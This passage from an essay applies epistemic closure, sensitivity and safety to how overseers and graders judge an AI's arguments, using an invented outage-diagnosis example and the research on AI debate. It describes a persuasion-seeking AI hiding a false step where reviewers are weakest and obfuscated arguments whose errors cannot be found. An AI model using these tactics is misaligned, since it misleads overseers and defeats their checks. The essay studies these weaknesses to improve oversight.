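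Under Nozick's condition, you can also know a conjunction without knowing one of its halves. The belief "I have hands, and BIV is false" is sensitive, like the belief about the headache and the limbs, although its second half is not. The chapter *Sensitivity* notes that Nozick accepted this result while admitting that the principle he was giving up is plausible.

Giving up closure does not save Nozick's account, because he kept two other principles. One is that if you know P and deduce "P or Q", you know "P or Q". The other is that if you know P, you can know whatever is logically equivalent to it. Suppose you know H and deduce "H, or BIV is false". Since H implies that BIV is false, this claim is logically equivalent to "BIV is false". You can therefore know that BIV is false, which Nozick denies. Alspector-Kelly concludes that Nozick's account is inconsistent as written, and that Dretske's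 is too.

### Why Dretske accepted the exceptions

Dretske's best-known example involves a zebra. You are at the zoo, and the animal in front of you looks like a zebra and is one. You seem to know that it is a zebra, and it follows that it is not a mule cleverly disguised as one. But you have run no test that a disguised mule would fail, and Dretske thought it obvious that you could not rule one out by deduction alone.

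Alspector-Kelly supports this with an argument that he partly owes to a 2006 paper by White. Before you look at the animal, you can predict that you will conclude it is not a mule disguised as a zebra. If it looks like a zebra, you will infer that it is a zebra and so not a disguised mule. If it looks like anything else, you will conclude that it is not a mule disguised as a zebra. You will reach the same conclusion whatever is in the paddock, so you cannot learn from the procedure that the conclusion is true.

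Critics point out how strange it sounds to say "I know that I have hands, but I don't know that I'm not a handless brain in a vat", and many think such sentences refute any theory that allows them. Alspector-Kelly answers that they sound wrong mainly in the first person. Suppose he and his wife read a station timetable, and while she buys coffee he asks the ticket agent whether it has changed and learns that it hasn't. He would happily say that she knows when the train leaves, but not that she knows the timetable is unchanged. The reply has some force, but the example sounds natural partly because he checked with the agent, and an overseer often has nobody who has made an equivalent check.

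### A strong claim that passes and a weak one that fails

The same pattern can appear in a grader's results. In this invented example, two things cause the shop's outages, full disks and faulty updates, and never both at once. The shop has replayed 400 past outages:

- Full disks caused 300. The AI blamed the disk each time, and the engineer believed it.
- Updates that left error messages caused 98. The AI reported the messages, and she blamed the update.
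- Updates that deleted their own error messages caused the other 2. The AI blamed the disk, and she believed it.

The *disk claim* is that a full disk caused the outage. It implies the *no-deletion claim*, that the outage did not come from an update that deleted its own error messages. The engineer believes the no-deletion claim only when she infers it from the disk claim.

| | Disk claim | No-deletion claim |
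|---|---|---|
| True in | 300 of 400 outages | 398 of 400 outages |
| Engineer convinced when it is true | 100% | 75% |
| Engineer convinced when it is false | 2% | 100% |
| Probability before the AI's argument | 75% | 99.5% |
| Probability once she is convinced | 99.3% | 99.3% |

A grader who allows a false-acceptance rate of 5% will pass the disk claim and fail the weaker no-deletion claim that it implies, and both verdicts are correct. The AI's argument is excellent evidence that the disk was at fault, but it slightly lowers the probability of the no-deletion claim, because a deleting update would produce clean logs. Such updates are rare, so the engineer may remain nearly certain of the no-deletion claim, but she was more certain before she read the argument.

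Roush tries to combine sensitivity with a form of closure. Her original theory counted people as knowing whatever they deduced from other things they knew. They could repeat this without limit, and so count as knowing claims they could judge hardly better than chance. Roush therefore changed the rule so that the deduction must start from a claim the person tracks, and an evaluator decides how many steps to allow. With every threshold at 0.95, she calculates that the probability of rejecting a false conclusion is at least 0.90 after one step, 0.86 after two and 0.81 after three. If the overseer believes the conclusion only because of the premise, she calculates that one step causes no loss.

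The engineer's case shows that these guarantees depend on a further assumption. She rejects the disk claim in 98% of the cases where it is false, and she believes the no-deletion claim only because of the disk claim. By Roush's calculation, she should reject the no-deletion claim in at least 98% of the cases where it is false, but she rejects it in none of them. Roush assumes that a person is at least as likely to reject the premise when the conclusion is false as when the premise is false, because a false conclusion implies a false premise. But the premise may be most convincing in the very cases where the conclusion is false, as with disguised mules, vats and deleted error messages.

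### Whether safety keeps closure

Safety requires a claim to be true only in the close worlds where the person believes it. Schulz (2020), in *Finding Closure for Safety*, points out that requiring truth in every close world would be too strict. A grandfather who sees his gravely ill granddaughter awake in hospital knows that she is alive, although she could easily have died that morning. The stricter requirement would preserve closure, since whatever follows from a claim is true in every world where the claim is true, but this simple argument doesn't work for the weaker requirement.

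Murphy (2005), in *Closure failures for safety*, argued that safety can violate closure just as sensitivity does. In his case, as Schulz describes it, Harriet sees a red barn and infers that there is a barn in the field. The mayor had held a lottery that was 99% likely to put a green facade there instead. She could easily have inferred the false belief that there was a barn from "there is a green barn", though she could not easily have believed falsely that there was a *red* barn.

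Alspector-Kelly (2011) constructed a similar case. Luke sees on a phone app that his expensive car is in its usual bay and infers that nobody has stolen it. The garage attendant has started stealing one car a night. If the car were missing from the bay, Luke would assume the attendant had moved it and would still believe that nobody had stolen it.

Schulz's first answer is to count the premises as part of the method, so that inferring from "my car is in bay B1" and inferring from "the attendant has moved my car" are different methods. Alspector-Kelly had already given a harder version of the case, in which the attendant would disable the app and tell Luke by phone that the car was still in B1. Luke would then have the same premise but believe it for a different reason. Schulz therefore also counts how the person came to believe each premise as part of the method. With that addition, safety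 preserves closure for any number of premises. In any close world where the person believes the conclusion Q by the same method, she also believes each premise in the same way. If her beliefs in the premises are safe, the premises are true in that world, and so is Q, because they imply it.

The drawback of this answer is that it makes the method very specific, so safety is easy to satisfy. Schulz prefers instead to treat inferring something from knowledge and inferring it from mere belief as different methods. This also preserves closure, but Schulz accepts that people sometimes cannot tell which of the two they are using.

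*Is Knowledge Safe?* (Baumann 2008) gives a reason to distrust descriptions of this kind. Two bank robbers, Gottit and Nogood, each work in a perfect mask of the other. Once, Gottit's mask slips, and Frank sees his face and knows who he is. Yet Frank could easily have seen Nogood in his Gottit mask and believed the same thing falsely. A defender of safety can say that seeing Gottit and seeing a Gottit mask are different methods, but Baumann finds it hard to see any relevant difference except that Frank's belief is true in one case and false in the other. If so, "seeing Gottit" is as uninformative a description as "accepting a sound argument". According to Schulz, Sven Bernecker and Jonathan Kvanvig dispute safety's advantage more directly, holding that safety and sensitivity are on a par with respect to closure.

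Alspector-Kelly thinks that even where safety preserves closure, it does so too easily. Being a brain in a vat is not a close possibility, so your belief that you are not one would be just as safe if you had got it from an astrologer. Deducing it from the fact that you have hands therefore adds nothing to its safety, although closure was supposed to explain how deduction gives people knowledge. The same problem applies to the engineer's belief in the no-deletion claim. If deleting updates are not a close possibility, her belief is safe whether or not she reads the AI's argument.

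Williamson thinks that sensitivity and safety do not really differ. On his account of the word "would", a counterfactual concerns whichever possibilities are relevant in the conversation. Mentioning the vat makes it relevant, which lengthens the list of relevant worlds halfway through the argument. If the list stays fixed, both conditions require that there be no relevant world in which the person believes the claim falsely. Closure then holds for both, provided that she believes the conclusion because of the premises. Williamson's account of "would" is controversial, but a grader can keep the list fixed without accepting it.

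In the shop's test, the list is the 400 outages. If the grader allows no errors, the disk claim and the no-deletion claim both fail, because the engineer accepted both in two outages where both were false. If the grader excludes those two outages, both pass. The claims got different verdicts because the grader included those outages and tolerated a 2% error rate for the disk claim.

### Many small risks

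Most graders have to tolerate some errors, and these add up over a long argument. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that they are all true is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. For 100 steps it is about 37%. The conclusion may still be true when a step is false, but then the argument no longer supports it. If the steps are not independent, the chance that they are all true can be anywhere from 50% to 99% for 50 steps, and as low as zero for 100. To be 95% sure that 50 independent steps are all true, the overseer would need each to have about a 99.9% chance of being true.

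Sensitivity and high probability can therefore be lost at different kinds of step. Weakening a claim can destroy sensitivity, but it cannot make the claim less probable, because a claim is always at least as probable as any claim that implies it. Joining many probable claims, however, can produce an improbable one.

A familiar philosophical example of the problem is an author who is confident of every statement in her book but admits that some of them are probably wrong. Suppose she in fact knows that each statement is true. Multi-premise closure implies that she can also know that the book contains no mistakes, although her own evidence makes that unlikely.

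Such cases put pressure on safety as well. Lasonen and Hawthorne, in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, start from a rough version of the safety condition. Suppose you believe 100 independent claims about the future, each with a 99% chance of being true, and they all turn out true. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The chance that at least one of the claims would be false was about 63%.
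2. What had a high chance of happening could easily have happened, so in some close world at least one of the claims is false.
3. You believe that claim in the close world too, so at least one of your 100 beliefs is unsafe and you do not know it.

If nothing relevant distinguishes the claims, it is hard to say that you know any of them.

In his *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, Williamson grants that the difficulty arises for all but the most extreme theories of knowledge. He responds by denying step 2. On his view, safety is modal rather than probabilistic, so an event can have a high chance and still happen in no close world. If each of the 100 claims is true in every close world, then so is their conjunction, and you can know it even though its chance was only 37%. Williamson (2014) adds that philosophers who overlook such improbable knowledge will find failures of closure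 more plausible than they should.

He may be right about knowledge. But if the engineer's recovery plan requires all 100 claims to be true, plans like hers will fail about 63 times in 100, and being told that she knows the conjunction would be no reason to rely on it.

Some philosophers hope to give up multi-premise closure but keep single-premise closure. Lasonen-Aarnio (2008), in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk*, argues that we must keep both or give up both, because a person can also make mistakes while deducing. A chain of 100 inferences from one certain fact, each with an independent 1% chance of a mistake, has about a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. That is the same as the chance that 100 independent premises are all true when each has a 1% chance of being false.

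### When reviewers grade the steps separately

Suppose the shop divides the AI's argument about the outage among several reviewers, each of whom judges one step. One step is that the logs show a database short of disk space before the update, and another is that a full disk stops payments. Both are true. The AI concludes that the disk stopped payments. But a database short of space is not necessarily full, and no reviewer was responsible for noticing that the argument had moved from one to the other. Since the argument can be bad even when every reviewer is right, somebody has to grade the inferences as well as the statements.

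Acceptance can still be good evidence for the conclusion of a long argument. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of false steps, wrongly reject 1% of true ones, and accept an argument only if every step passes. They will accept an argument with 50 true steps about 61% of the time. If the inferences are valid, an argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false step, and reviewers will accept a 50-step argument with exactly one false step about 6% of the time. Acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 10, the same as for an argument with one step. The extra steps lead reviewers to reject many good arguments, but they do not make acceptance weaker evidence.

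That calculation assumes that the reviewers catch every kind of false step equally often. An AI that is looking for whatever convinces them can put its one false step in any of 50 places, and it does best to choose the one where they are weakest. If they catch only 20% of false steps about database internals, and the AI always puts its false step there, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2, even though their average catch rate has not changed.

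Debate between AIs has a related problem. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false, and so that some step is wrong, but not which one. To the judge, this looks much like a sound argument whose opponent merely insists that it contains a mistake. If the judge always sides with the opponent, sound long arguments lose too. Under the assumptions above, a 100-step argument can be more likely unsound than sound even when each step, examined alone, deserves 99% confidence, so the opponent may have no single step worth attacking.

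Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other assigns each a probability instead of having to find the error. They prove that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent, but only under stability assumptions, which roughly require that the answer not depend on very small changes in the probabilities. Arguments that fail because of many tiny doubts are the most likely to violate these assumptions.

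### "This argument has not misled me"

Suppose the AI's argument has convinced the engineer of *p*, that the update did not cause the outage. If *p* is true, the argument has not convinced her of a falsehood about the update. She can deduce this from *p*, so single-premise closure implies that if she knows *p*, she can also know that the argument has not misled her about the update.

Her belief that the argument has not misled her cannot be sensitive. If it were false, the argument would have led her to believe *p* when *p* was false. She would then draw the same inference from *p* and conclude that the argument had not misled her. This is true however good the argument is, however careful she is and however often the AI lies, because being misled includes not realizing it. An assurance from the AI that nothing in its argument was misleading would not help, since a misleading argument could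 end with the same assurance.

The overseer's belief that the argument has not misled her is safe exactly when there is no close world in which it misleads her, because whenever it does mislead her, she still believes that it has not. But she wanted to find out whether there is such a world. If she cites safety to support her confidence, she is assuming that the AI is not deceptive.

When an argument convinces the engineer, she should become less confident that it has not misled her. Suppose the AI told to defend *p* convinces her 80% of the time when *p* is true and 60% of the time when it is false, and *p* is 75% likely at the start. Before she reads the argument, the chance that it will mislead her is 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%, so she can be 85% sure that it will not. If it convinces her, her confidence in *p* should rise from 75% to 80%, but her confidence that the argument has not misled her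 should fall from 85% to 80%.

Having many such beliefs is no better than having one. Alspector-Kelly describes someone who looks at 1,000 coloured cards, notes each time that the card looks red and is red, or looks blue and is blue, and concludes that her colour vision was right every time. She would have concluded this however bad her colour vision was. The engineer would make the same mistake if she listed 100 outages, recorded each time that the AI had cleared the update and that the update was harmless, and took the list as proof that the AI is reliable. The list is evidence only if she learned the causes of the outages from something other than the AI's arguments.

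Closure also seems to permit ignoring new evidence, a puzzle that goes back to Kripke. If *p* is true, any future evidence against *p* is misleading. An engineer who knows *p* could apparently deduce this in advance and, when a colleague finds an error message from the update the next morning, dismiss it without looking. Few philosophers think she should, though they disagree about where the reasoning fails. Since the AI convinced her, the error message is the first thing she has come across that might have been different if the update had been at fault.
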